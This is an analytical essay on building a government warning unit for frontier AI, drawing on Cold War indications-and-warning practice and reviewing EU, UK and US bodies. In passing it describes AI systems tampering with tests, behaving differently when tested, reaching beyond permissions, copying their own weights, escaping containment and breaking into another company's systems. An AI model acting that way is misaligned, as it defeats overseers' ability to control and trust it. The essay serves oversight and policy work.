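# Organizing a Government Warning Function for Frontier AI

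## What a warning function is and what it would watch

A warning function is a group of people with a standing mandate to detect a coming danger and tell decision-makers about it early enough for them to act. Governments have mostly built such groups to warn of military attack. The United States set up its own early in the Cold War, when the attack on Pearl Harbor was still a recent memory, and has reorganized it several times since. Some researchers and policy institutes now want to apply the same method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those used only inside the companies that build them.

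Intelligence officers use a method called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the signs that should precede a particular danger, watch for them, and warn when they appear.

### The parts and how they fit together

The work starts with a warning problem, a specific danger with its own scenario and list of signs. A Soviet attack on Western Europe, for example, was a warning problem. "Instability in Europe" would be a poor choice, because nobody could list the signs that should come before it.

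The entries on the list are indicators. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook based on some twenty-five years of warning work, defined an indicator as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. An indication is evidence that the adversary is actually taking the step. It can be almost anything, including a photograph, a call-up of reservists, an agent's report, or the absence of something that should be there. People outside the field tend to use the two words interchangeably and then confuse what they have seen with what they only expected to see.

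Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a Cold War article from the CIA's journal, described the lists that US analysts were compiling of steps the Soviet Union might take before a surprise attack. They ranged from long-range steps, such as an intensified effort to build up some military capability, to steps so urgent and costly that they seemed to commit the state to war. For example, an American diplomat in Moscow might notice that a few subway stations had closed and that the fire engines were gone from their usual places, which could mean late-stage civil defense preparations. The diplomat's report would go to a watch office, a desk staffed day and night, where the duty officer would check it and alert counterparts in other agencies.

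The report alone proves little, since subway stations also close for repairs. But the analysts can check their list for what else should be visible if the cause is mobilization, and ask collectors to look for it. If collectors then find trains full of reservists, a pattern has begun to form. The analysts write a warning product, a document describing what has changed and how likely the danger is. Patton wanted analysts to issue such warnings early and make them gradually firmer. The first might convey only unease, a later one might warn that hostilities could be imminent if certain further steps followed, and the last would state flatly that an attack was coming. A warning officer, a named senior official, delivers the warnings and is personally responsible for warning, so that after a failure there is no doubt whose job it was.

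Grabo argued against leaving warning to the analysts who already follow the news every day, because they are overwhelmed with new material, while the revealing item may have arrived months earlier and looked worthless at the time. She also observed that new signs sometimes stop appearing in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack. A daily bulletin then gives the impression that the threat is fading when it may be growing.

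### The American institutions

In Patton's day these parts were real offices. The Watch Committee, a weekly meeting of senior officers from the main intelligence agencies, lasted from 1950 to 1975. Its staff, the National Indications Center, had 25 members, a 24-hour duty officer and a work cycle that ended each Friday with a printed report. Patton believed that hammering out conclusions jointly kept false alarms down. Others came to see the same habit as the defect. Officials recorded in the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), a memorandum of 6 March, that the committee's "least common denominator approach" had drawn much criticism, and that intelligence officers wanted narrower priorities and a better location for the staff. Grabo, who had worked for the committee throughout its existence, thought that the correct judgment in a crisis usually came from a minority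 scattered across all the agencies, which a compromise text would bury. On 3 March 1975 a Special Assistant for Strategic Warning and a Strategic Warning Staff with ten analysts took over. (The CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff*, a later paper, dates the staff to 1974, but the memorandum's writer set down the exact day within the same week.)

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the agencies had reported the signs of an Arab attack on Israel, but nobody had turned them into a clear warning. The Director of Central Intelligence responded in August 1974 with the Alert Memorandum, an interagency warning product reserved for developments worth the attention of national leaders. *National Intelligence Warning*, by a National Security Agency manager, reports that about 24 memoranda were issued in two years, then none for more than two years. In August 1978 the staff of the House intelligence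 committee urged the Director to put someone in charge of warning. He created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, and the next memorandum went out on 29 November. The Director's charter for the post, also titled *National Intelligence Warning* (1979), took effect on 23 May 1979, which is probably why later accounts date the post to that year. The charter allowed the officer to warn the President directly when time was short.

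The post ended in 2011. Officials said the reason was that warning was the mission of all analysts, according to *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a RAND paper by Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018). The underlying worry was that a single office makes the mission depend on one personality and lets everyone else neglect it. Critics answered that if everyone is a warning analyst, no one is accountable for a failure. Weinbaum and colleagues found a reasonable case on each side. The choice seems less stark, though, given that the 1979 charter made detection everyone's duty and still put one official in charge of pulling it together. The Defense Intelligence Agency was moving the other way at the time. The Arab protests of 2010 and 2011 convinced its officials that indications and warning needed reviving, according to *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic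 Warning Mission*, a report by DVIDS, the US military's news service.

### Strategic warning, forecasts and incident response

The 1979 directive defined strategic warning as intelligence about a threat of hostilities, which could come at any time before they began. Tactical warning, the kind radar gives, was notice that the enemy had already started hostilities, and it came between the launch of the attack and its arrival.

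Later writers replaced this line with spans of time, for example six months to two years for strategic warning and days to weeks for tactical. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, thinks these spans do harm because an agency can cite them to claim a subject or get rid of one, and because neither span covers a threat that is turning from a distant concern into a crisis. In his view, how much notice is enough depends on how fast the danger develops and when the people who must respond make their decisions. Despite his criticism, the term strategic warning is still usable if it means notice that a serious danger is developing, given while policy can still change the outcome, without a fixed number of months. For AI, a strategic warning might leave a legislature time to pass a law, and a tactical warning might leave an operator time to disconnect a server.

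A warning, unlike a forecast, must reach someone who can act on it. A forecaster might state a 20 percent chance that an AI system will be able to run a damaging cyberattack unaided by the end of next year, and that forecast is complete even if no official reads it. For Grabo, a warning did not exist until the policymaker had received it and knew that it was a warning. Robert Gates, who ran US intelligence in the early 1990s, wrote in a memorandum that Weinbaum and colleagues reproduce that to warn is to sound an alarm, with the implication that policy may have to change. A warning must also be well timed. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former holder of the warning post, who said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." A warning that comes too early damages the unit's credibility or reaches officials before they have any workable option.

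Warning analysts also choose their subjects differently. Most intelligence analysts settle on the most likely outcome and defend it, whereas *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) asks warning analysts to attend to possibilities over probabilities. An older CIA article, *Watchman for All Seasons*, describes their task as "the steady contemplation, and sometimes the courageous advocacy of ominous cases." A danger with a one-in-ten chance can deserve a warning if the damage would be grave and the time to prevent it is running out. But Proctor also wants warnings to persuade, and an office whose job is to persuade people of ominous cases will sooner or later oversell one. Stating the odds gives some protection against this, so a good warning product includes a forecast.

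Incident response begins once harm has started. Responders contain the damage, repair what they can and find out what happened. Their findings matter to a warning unit because a small incident can indicate a larger danger. A failed break-in at an AI company does little damage, but it may show that somebody wants the company's models.

### What there is to watch in frontier AI

A unit for frontier AI would track new capabilities, companies' internal use of new systems before release, foreign programmes, model theft, and systems that act outside their authorization. The 1979 directive covered only foreign events, but much of this list concerns domestic companies, which is one reason to ask whether a method built for military mobilization suits frontier AI. The signs would appear at different stages of a model's development, so it helps to know how companies build one.

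A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a program that takes in text (often images and sound as well) and produces more. A company building one first gathers tens of thousands of specialized chips, along with electricity and data. Construction on this scale is hard to hide, so it gives outside observers some of the earliest signs that a new model is coming. The next stage is pretraining, which takes weeks or months. The program repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and after each batch of guesses an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that later guesses are slightly better. Engineers can predict fairly well how the average error will fall, but they can't tell from the error which abilities the model will gain. Because nobody programs those abilities individually, developers find out what a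 model can do largely by trying it.

Next, in a stage called post-training, the company trains the same weights further on examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and problems with solutions that a computer can check, such as writing software that must pass a test. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and, increasingly, into an agent that carries out long tasks with a web browser or a command line. This stage can make a model much more capable without any new building that a satellite could photograph. The first signs of unwelcome behavior can also appear here, for instance when a model tampers with the test instead of solving the problem.

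The company's staff then test the model, sometimes with help from outside specialists or a government institute. They may ask it to find flaws in software, advise on a dangerous laboratory procedure or finish a day's worth of programming, and they may watch what it does when it has a chance to evade a restriction. The results are the most direct evidence of a new capability that anyone will probably get. A result showing that a model can do something is easier to trust than one showing that it can't, because the testers may have missed the best way to draw the ability out, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

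By this time the company's own staff may already be using the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, and they can do so for months before the public hears of it. Outsiders see almost nothing of this, though the company's logs would show a sudden speed-up in research, or a system that tried to access files or machines beyond its permissions. The most serious form of such behavior is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or correct the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes indicators for that danger alone.

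Most leading companies release a model by keeping its weights on computers they control and selling access, so they can monitor use, add restrictions and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that they cannot recall them. Publication therefore leaves officials with fewer ways to respond to a warning.

Theft has the same effect without the company's consent. The weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and a thief who copies them gets the trained model without paying for the training. Signs would include unusual flows of data out of a company's network and approaches to its employees. Foreign programmes go through the same stages as domestic ones, but a government watching from outside has to infer the middle stages from the chips and power that go in and the models that come out.

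### AI as the subject and AI as the tool

"AI and strategic warning" can also mean using AI to warn of other dangers. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report of the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and a centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined whether AI could help analysts foresee wars, coups and other political shocks. It found no system at the time that could predict such events reliably, which it attributed to scarce and inconsistent data and the difficulty of modeling individual leaders' decisions. It saw more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and to lay out possible outcomes just after a shock. A frontier AI unit would instead watch for dangers from AI itself.

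Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that intelligence agencies must use AI to warn about it well. This is plausible, since people who never work with these systems will struggle to tell a real jump in ability from a good demonstration. A frontier AI unit might well use a model to sort its incoming reports, but it would then depend on the kind of system it exists to watch, so its analysts would have to read some of the raw reports themselves.

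## Does a method built for military mobilization suit AI?

The working habits of indications and warning would carry over to frontier AI fairly well, but the Cold War indicator lists would not. They describe how a state goes to war, and a company training a model does few of the same things. A government therefore has to judge whether enough of the method remains once analysts have replaced the lists.

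### What the military method takes for granted

Grabo limited warning intelligence to armed action by hostile states, conflicts those states might enter, significant fighting between other countries, and terrorism. In all of these, someone on the other side decides to act, and part of the analyst's job is to work out whether they have made that decision yet.

The method also assumes that a decision to attack sets off preparations that take time and leave traces. An army has to call up reservists, move fuel and ammunition, and clear hospital beds. Grabo found that analysts could often trace such preparations back for months once they knew the threat was real. The steps come in a roughly known order because armies follow doctrine and rehearse it in exercises that foreign analysts can study in peacetime. An unmistakable event, such as tanks crossing a border, eventually shows whether the warning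 was right. Governments also hold the relevant information. Their own satellites and agents collect it, and their own officers know enough about military forces to interpret it.

Real cases were messier than this. Grabo thought that anyone who read the newspapers in August 1939 could judge the danger of war about as well as a head of state. Before Pearl Harbor, almost nobody in a position of influence saw the attack coming, although Japan's military buildup and aims were nearly as well known as Hitler's. She called warning a "hypothesis whose validity can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late." *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of impending conflict, and every officer contested the others' definitions. The fair comparison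 for AI is with military warning as it was in practice, often ambiguous and often unsuccessful.

The assumptions also belong to the indicator lists more than to warning itself. *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (Gentry and Gordon, 2019), a history and assessment of the field, treats indications and warning as one analytic method among several. Its definition of strategic warning, which Gilmour quotes in the *Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, covers the "potential for, or actually impending, events of major significance to national interests," along with a recommendation that leaders consider acting. The definition requires no enemy or attack, so a dangerous new AI capability would qualify. Not everyone in the field would accept that definition. In *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, a review of the book, Manosevitz wrote that people probably agree on nothing about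 strategic warning analysis except that it is important.

### How frontier AI differs

Some AI dangers involve an adversary who makes decisions. A foreign service planning to steal a model's weights has to pick a target and recruit or hack somebody, and Grabo's approach applies to it almost directly. But a company that only wants to sell a better programming assistant may train a model that also turns out to be good at breaking into networks, though nobody intended it. Outsiders may be able to see the results of the managers' decisions to buy chips and start training, but an analyst would learn very little about the danger from knowing the managers' intentions.

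Developers may discover a model's capability only after training. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this with accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems, despite extensive testing, behaved in ways that their designers had not foreseen and their operators could not stop in time. Spying may therefore give no warning before such a capability appears, whereas a good enough spy could steal the plan for a surprise attack, because at least a few people on the other side know it.

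Preparations for a large training run are easy to see by comparison. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, which he wants them to keep. He estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, and notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

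Such a wide range makes planning difficult. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, two years of progress at the low estimate would reduce that to about 11,000 chips, which would still need a large facility. At the high estimate, it would take fewer than 30, which would fit in an office. Barnett also raises what he calls a more speculative possibility, an entirely new and far cheaper way of building AI. Like post-training, a small change to an algorithm may leave no physical trace.

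Still, falling chip requirements mostly help developers who reach a capability after someone else has. The first developer to reach a new level of ability will probably need a very large number of chips, because frontier companies tend to use efficiency gains to build even stronger models. Physical signs should therefore give some warning when a capability first appears, but much less as it spreads.

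The order of events is only partly known. Companies usually go through the stages of building a model in the same order, but the military sequence ends in an attack, while this one ends in a product launch that usually leads to no disaster. Nobody has a comparable sequence running from a capability to a disaster. Analysts might instead have to use something like Barnett's scheme, which lists fifteen ways governments could lose control of the situation, including chip smuggling and the publication of a dangerous model's weights, and shows which ones cause or worsen others. An indicator list based on such a scheme would branch, and analysts would have to revise it often.

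There may also be no recognizable event at the end. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, with AI systems gaining influence over social, economic and other decisions. Barnett thinks it may be difficult or impossible to know when governments have passed the point of no return. Gradual change is awkward for a warning unit because officials can dismiss each step as small, and the unit can't point to a single day when its warning proved correct.

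Cold War analysts had some experience with long-term warning problems. Grabo described Berlin and Southeast Asia as "almost chronic" ones, and a warning judgment could concern a change in a conflict already under way. An AI unit's analysts could do something similar by organizing their lists around steps that are hard to undo. Barnett rates each of his fifteen pathways by reversibility. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, while a state that has refused international inspection can later accept it. The release of such a model also happens on a specific date, even if the harm comes slowly afterwards.

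The last assumption, that the government owns the information, fails most plainly, because a company may know what its model can do months before any official does. Even before frontier AI, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a report by outside experts for the Defense Intelligence Agency, found that the US defense establishment no longer led militarily relevant innovation. The report came from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) found that a closed culture, low salaries and slow security checks still made it hard for intelligence agencies to learn from outside scientists or hire them.

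The National Academies observed that where private firms lead, the government can get only the products available to adversaries and ordinary consumers. It may have no access to a model that a company uses internally and has not released. Legal reporting duties can narrow this gap in access, but the unit would then depend on companies to recognize what is worth reporting.

### Too few cases, and the danger of politics

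Two other objections would apply even if the five assumptions held.

Military analysts could check their lists against past crises. Grabo had seen the Korean War, the Hungarian revolt, the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and she observed that after every great warning crisis, investigators found relevant facts that analysts had but did not consider. AI systems have broken out of their permitted limits, but there has been no large-scale AI disaster whose earlier signs investigators could reconstruct. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven of its indicators for loss of control have already appeared in experiments or in use, while conceding that there was no hard evidence of the potential for loss of control when it published. It is therefore unknown whether these signs precede loss of control. An indicator that keeps appearing for years with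 nothing following may be either a very early sign or a worthless one.

This objection seems right to me as far as validation goes, and no method of analysis would remove it.

 
Analysts can only treat new indicators as provisional, test them against smaller incidents, and drop the ones that prove useless.

The political objection is that most frontier AI is ordinary commerce. A Cold War report that Soviet troops were massing didn't drive away any American company's customers, but a report that a company's next model is dangerous could delay a launch, move a share price or help a competitor. The company therefore has every reason to contest the report, and its rivals have some reason to encourage it. Politicians who favor the industry may want a milder report, and those who oppose it may want a more alarming one. The council's 2005 committee admitted that it is difficult to tell when a technical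 advance points to a threat and when it points to a benefit to society, and advances in general-purpose models often point to both. This is a serious argument against giving an intelligence agency unrestricted authority over domestic companies, but a weaker one against indicator lists, because analysts who have published their criteria in advance find it harder to change a finding to suit somebody.

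### The case for the method

The supply chain is the closest thing in AI to a mobilization, because a company has to order its chips and arrange the money, power and buildings before training starts. Barnett points out that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that similarly few companies supply the special memory and the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon). He expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Few Cold War indicators could be traced to so few suppliers, although a hidden foreign programme would be harder for a government to detect.

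An analyst can't tell from a new data center what the model trained in it will be able to do. But Grabo held that analysts could sometimes judge an attack probable weeks or months ahead without knowing its date. An AI unit could similarly report that a company was gathering what it needed for a much larger training run, and ask for closer testing of the resulting model, without claiming to know whether or when that model would become dangerous.

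A list made in advance also makes it harder to explain signs away. Grabo compared warning to a trial in which the jury is unconvinced by considerable evidence because the defendant has a good reputation, has never done such a thing before and has no clear motive. Officials could easily say the same of an AI model. Suppose that in January a unit lists any unrequested attempt by a model to copy its own weights as a sign of danger. In June a company reports such an attempt and blames a confusing test. The analysts may accept the explanation, and it may well be correct, but they have to do so on the record and judge the attempt by a standard they set before they had any reason to soften it.

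A list can also make people miss what isn't on it. The National Research Council's 2005 committee wanted a disciplined method but feared that too much rigor would create "a new set of blinders" and lead to new failures of imagination. An AI unit would need someone whose job includes reading reports that match nothing on the list.

As evidence for the method, Grabo cited analysts who had used it to correctly forecast both the North Korean attack in 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer to the field objected that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed them. The forecasts were impressive, but Grabo was a practitioner defending her craft, and a list of successes doesn't show how many false alarms came with them.

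### Terrorism, disease and cyber attacks

Supporters can also point out that governments have already extended warning to threats other than armies. Grabo argued in 2002 that the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11 had changed the targets but left the analytic problems much the same. Terrorists need no railways or reservists, so their preparations are small and easily mistaken for ordinary activity. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) recalls that both intelligence officers and the novelist Tom Clancy had imagined airliners as weapons years before 2001. But no forecasting system was tracking the steps that would make such an attack possible, such as flying lessons. The example supports watching for indicators, but because nobody was tracking them, it does not show how well the practice works.

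Disease warning can work without an adversary who makes a decision or a set day on which an outbreak begins. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus, a warning sign chosen in advance, in London's sewage before any case of paralysis had appeared there. They responded in time by offering young children in the city an extra dose of vaccine. Much of the information in this field also starts outside central government, with doctors and laboratories that must by law report certain diseases. However, epidemiologists can learn what a sign means from thousands of past outbreaks, an advantage that AI analysts lack.

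In cyber security, private companies often learn of attacks before the government does. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye, while investigating a breach of its own network, discovered that intruders had tampered with updates to software made by SolarWinds, another American company. The same updates had let the intruders into several US government departments, where they had been for months. The government learned of the operation because FireEye reported it. The case shows that private information can reach officials, but it arrived late. Many of the technical traces that cyber defenders share also reveal attacks already in progress, which makes them closer to tactical warning than to strategic warning.

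None of the military assumptions seems indispensable, since people in each of these fields work without at least one of them. Frontier AI is harder because several are missing or weak at once.

### Technology warning, the closer precedent

The Defense Intelligence Agency had an office whose job was much like the one proposed for frontier AI. Its Technology Warning Division was supposed to give the earliest possible notice of technical developments that could undermine US military superiority. In 2003 the agency asked the National Research Council for access to outside scientists, and the resulting committee wrote *Avoiding Surprise*.

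The committee's method began with a military capability that the United States could not afford to lose. Analysts would ask which new technologies could threaten it in an adversary's hands, and what observable signs would show that an adversary was adopting them. They would then rate each technology on three scales:

- **Accessibility** had three levels. Anyone could buy or download a Level 1 technology. Level 2 required an investment of up to a few hundred thousand dollars, and Level 3 required millions or billions.
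- **Maturity** had four categories, with names taken from weather forecasting. In Futures, analysts had identified a possible threat but had seen no sign of it. In Watch, they monitored publications and communications for breakthroughs. Warning meant that the signs pointed to a working prototype, and Alert that a known adversary had an operational capability.
- **Consequence** described the damage to US forces, from a nuisance to the loss of a critical capability.

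The ratings would help the division set priorities. It would then ask other agencies to collect the missing information, describing it specifically enough for collectors unfamiliar with the technology to understand.

Much of this fits frontier AI. Training a new frontier model is a Level 3 activity, but Barnett notes that a few chips can run the finished model, which would put its use at around Level 2. A capability can therefore move down a level in a day if the weights are published or stolen, and analysts who watched only construction sites would miss the change. The committee also expected technologies to skip categories, because of breakthroughs or clever combinations of existing parts. It liked the categories partly because analysts could use them without predicting dates, which it considered "almost invariably inaccurate."

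The Alert category fits less well because it requires an adversary. A model that causes harm by accident could never reach it, however dangerous the model was. The National Research Council committee's advice on indicators is more helpful. US analysts had traditionally assumed that their country led in science and looked for signs that others were catching up. The committee told them to drop this assumption and develop new indicators from commercial activity, such as the movement of research spending and manufacturing around the world.

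The work had obvious limits. The committee met three times, for two days each, and its members tended to assess technologies they already knew. They had also looked at several lists of important technologies and had reason to distrust such lists. One came from a panel the CIA convened in 2001 to identify technologies likely to affect national security by 2015. Its top tier, as the National Research Council reproduced it, included gene therapy, nanotechnology and "image understanding," but not machine learning in general, the broader field behind today's frontier models.

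The committee's main institutional proposal was a standing committee to keep intelligence officers in touch with scientists, and the National Research Council set one up under the name TIGER (Technology Insight—Gauge, Evaluate, and Review). According to the council's *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2010), the Defense Intelligence Agency's Defense Warning Office sponsored TIGER, and by 2010 TIGER had taken part in two annual symposia with intelligence officers and the people who used their work.

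A more ambitious effort went worse. The Defense Warning Office and the Pentagon's research directorate wanted a "persistent" forecasting system that would run continuously and improve as new data arrived. In 2007 they paid for a pilot called X2, later renamed Signtific, which the Institute for the Future built to gather ideas from a wide public. They also asked the National Research Council for advice. Its first report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), warned that forecasts based only on historical data overstate gradual change and leave users vulnerable to sudden change. It recommended drawing on people of many ages, countries and languages, since young researchers and entrepreneurs produce much new technology but forecasters tend to consult established experts.

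The committee's second report was supposed to evaluate what Signtific had produced, but the committee found the output "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The data lacked detail, and nobody had recorded which region or culture each contribution came from, so the committee could not test whether a broader group would forecast differently from Western experts. The sponsors changed the assignment, and the committee held a one-day workshop in November 2009 to sketch something better.

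The new design started with stories of harmful futures instead of a list of technologies. Forecasters would work backward from each story to the developments that would have to come first, then watch for them. When participants found a story implausible, the National Research Council wanted them to explain why and identify what would have to change. Each of those changes would become a signpost. This is a practical way to turn skeptics' objections into AI indicators. For example, if a skeptic thinks no model could run a damaging cyberattack alone because models lose track of the goal after a few days, forecasters could measure how long models keep track of a goal.

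The committee proposed an open system for the public and a separate one inside government for classified or proprietary material. It thought a small team could build a first version with existing methods and modest funding. However, it delivered only a design, and its measures of success were loose. It wanted to judge the system by the value of its insights and the actions they prompted, not by the number of accurate predictions. That is reasonable for improbable dangers, but it would also let the people running a useless system claim success for a long time.

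In 2022 the National Academies were still urging intelligence agencies to build networks of outside experts to keep them informed about new science, much as the 2005 committee had recommended. Seventeen years of reports and symposia had evidently not solved the problem. This history suggests that a frontier AI unit would benefit more from regular contact with people who know the technology than from an elaborate forecasting platform. Smaller tools may still help. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has built a prototype indications and warning "watchboard" for Chinese AI from public data on researchers, institutions and their work. The prototype suggests that analysts can apply the method to AI even though they can't track it through movements of military equipment.

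### What to keep, change and drop

| Part of the method | Verdict | What it would mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separating expected signs from observed ones | Keep | Analysts write down each indicator before looking for it |
| Rereading old reports | Keep | A puzzling test result may make sense months later |
| Hearing the minority | Keep | Dissenting judgments reach officials intact |
| Reconstructing an adversary's decision | Adapt | Use it for theft and state programmes, and study capability directly elsewhere |
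| Watching physical preparations | Adapt | Track chips, power and buildings, mainly for the first appearance of a capability |
| Following a known sequence | Adapt | Use several branching paths and revise them often |
| Waiting for a final event | Adapt | Watch for steps that are hard to reverse, such as publication of weights |
| Relying on government collection | Adapt | Add company information and regular contact with outside experts |
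| Checking indicators against past cases | Adapt | Learn from smaller incidents and treat new indicators as provisional |
| Requiring hostile intent | Drop | Accidents and commercial products can be dangerous too |
| Reading a lack of physical signs as safety | Drop | An algorithmic change may leave no trace |
| Assuming that only foreigners can surprise | Drop | The surprise may come from a domestic company, which may be surprised itself |

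## Which existing AI bodies already act as warning units

Several organizations already test frontier models, count AI incidents or advise governments about them. Comparing them with the offices that used to warn of war shows how much of a warning unit each already has. A complete unit would have seven things:

1. A mandate to warn. Somebody in authority has told the body to give notice of coming dangers, which is a different job from studying them.
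2. Continuous watch. Staff look at new information when it arrives, including between scheduled publications.
3. A written indicator list for each danger.
4. Access to non-public information, such as a model that a company has not released.
5. Authority to issue an alert, even when the company concerned or another department would prefer silence.
6. A fixed route to decision-makers. A named official must receive the alert. A minister may happen to read an article on a website, but nobody can count on it.
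7. A record that can be scored. The body makes dated statements, specific enough for someone to check later.

A competent team could write a first indicator list in a few weeks, but access and authority usually require a law, or at least an agreement that a company is willing to sign.

### The European Union's power to alert

The European Union comes closest, at least on paper. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25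 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The panel must state the facts and its reasons in an alert. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself or request changes. It may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the company further duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But nothing requires the panel to issue an alert or the Commission to act on one.

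"Reason to suspect" is a suitably low standard of proof for a warning. "Concrete identifiable risk" is a higher standard, and could exclude the vague early unease that Patton wanted his analysts to report. For example, an expert who sees three odd test results from three companies may have good reason to worry without being able to name a model or a risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but a majority of the panel, 31 of 60 members, must approve it. The rule protects companies from one excitable expert, but it also carries the danger that Grabo saw in the old Watch Committee, where the group's judgment could obscure a correct minority view.

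Twenty of them could support a request for more information, because that takes only a third of the panel, but the AI Office may refuse the request, for instance if it foresees a risk to confidential data. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who drafts an alert unprompted apparently is not paid for it. Most members have full-time jobs at universities or research organizations, which makes unpaid work easy to put off.

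The Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026. The panel's first serious case came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small technology firms that described Europe's response to the break-in as "silence."

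The Commission's AI Office then sent its first legally binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered safety, security and outside testing. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, as the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records. It then contributed questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item from 25 November, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

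The Commission mentioned no qualified alert in that account, and none appears to have become public by late November 2026. The panel may still have issued one, since alerts are sent through a secure channel and may contain trade secrets. But its known work on the July break-in was incident response, in which its experts helped investigators ask better questions after the event.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it does not, the Commission might lack the power to follow up on a well-founded alert from the panel about such a model.

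The AI Office already does some monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that its staff briefed an advisory forum on 16 November about new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups. Its signatories complained that the law's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A legal power to demand information is less useful if nobody can verify the answers.

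### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less legal power but probably more practical knowledge. The government founded it in 2023, and by the time AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Companies give it access to some models before release, by agreement.

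The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it lists monitoring AI development and informing policymakers among its tasks. This is close to a mandate to warn, but by Gates's standard informing officials is not yet warning them. Ministers do seem to want something like early notice. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the Trends Report, describes the government's aim as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact."

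The same announcement identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Few technical specialists in any government have more direct access to its leader. However, that access depends on her holding both jobs and could end when she next changes roles. The 1979 charter, by contrast, attached the American officer's right to warn the President directly to the post.

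The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it and gave it a new emphasis on competitiveness and national security. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than leading American models and much easier to turn against their users with malicious instructions.

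CAISI is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact with the US government. This role helps it obtain models but makes it more awkward for CAISI to publicly raise an alarm about a company. Its findings go through the Commerce Department, though the Super Intelligence Force, whose head President Trump named in October 2026, may change how they reach the White House.

### Britain's revised cyber trend

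AISI's work on cyberattacks is a good test of what happens when an evaluator finds that a danger is growing faster than it thought. The institute gives models tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then compares these times with a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

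The institute then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double. It estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

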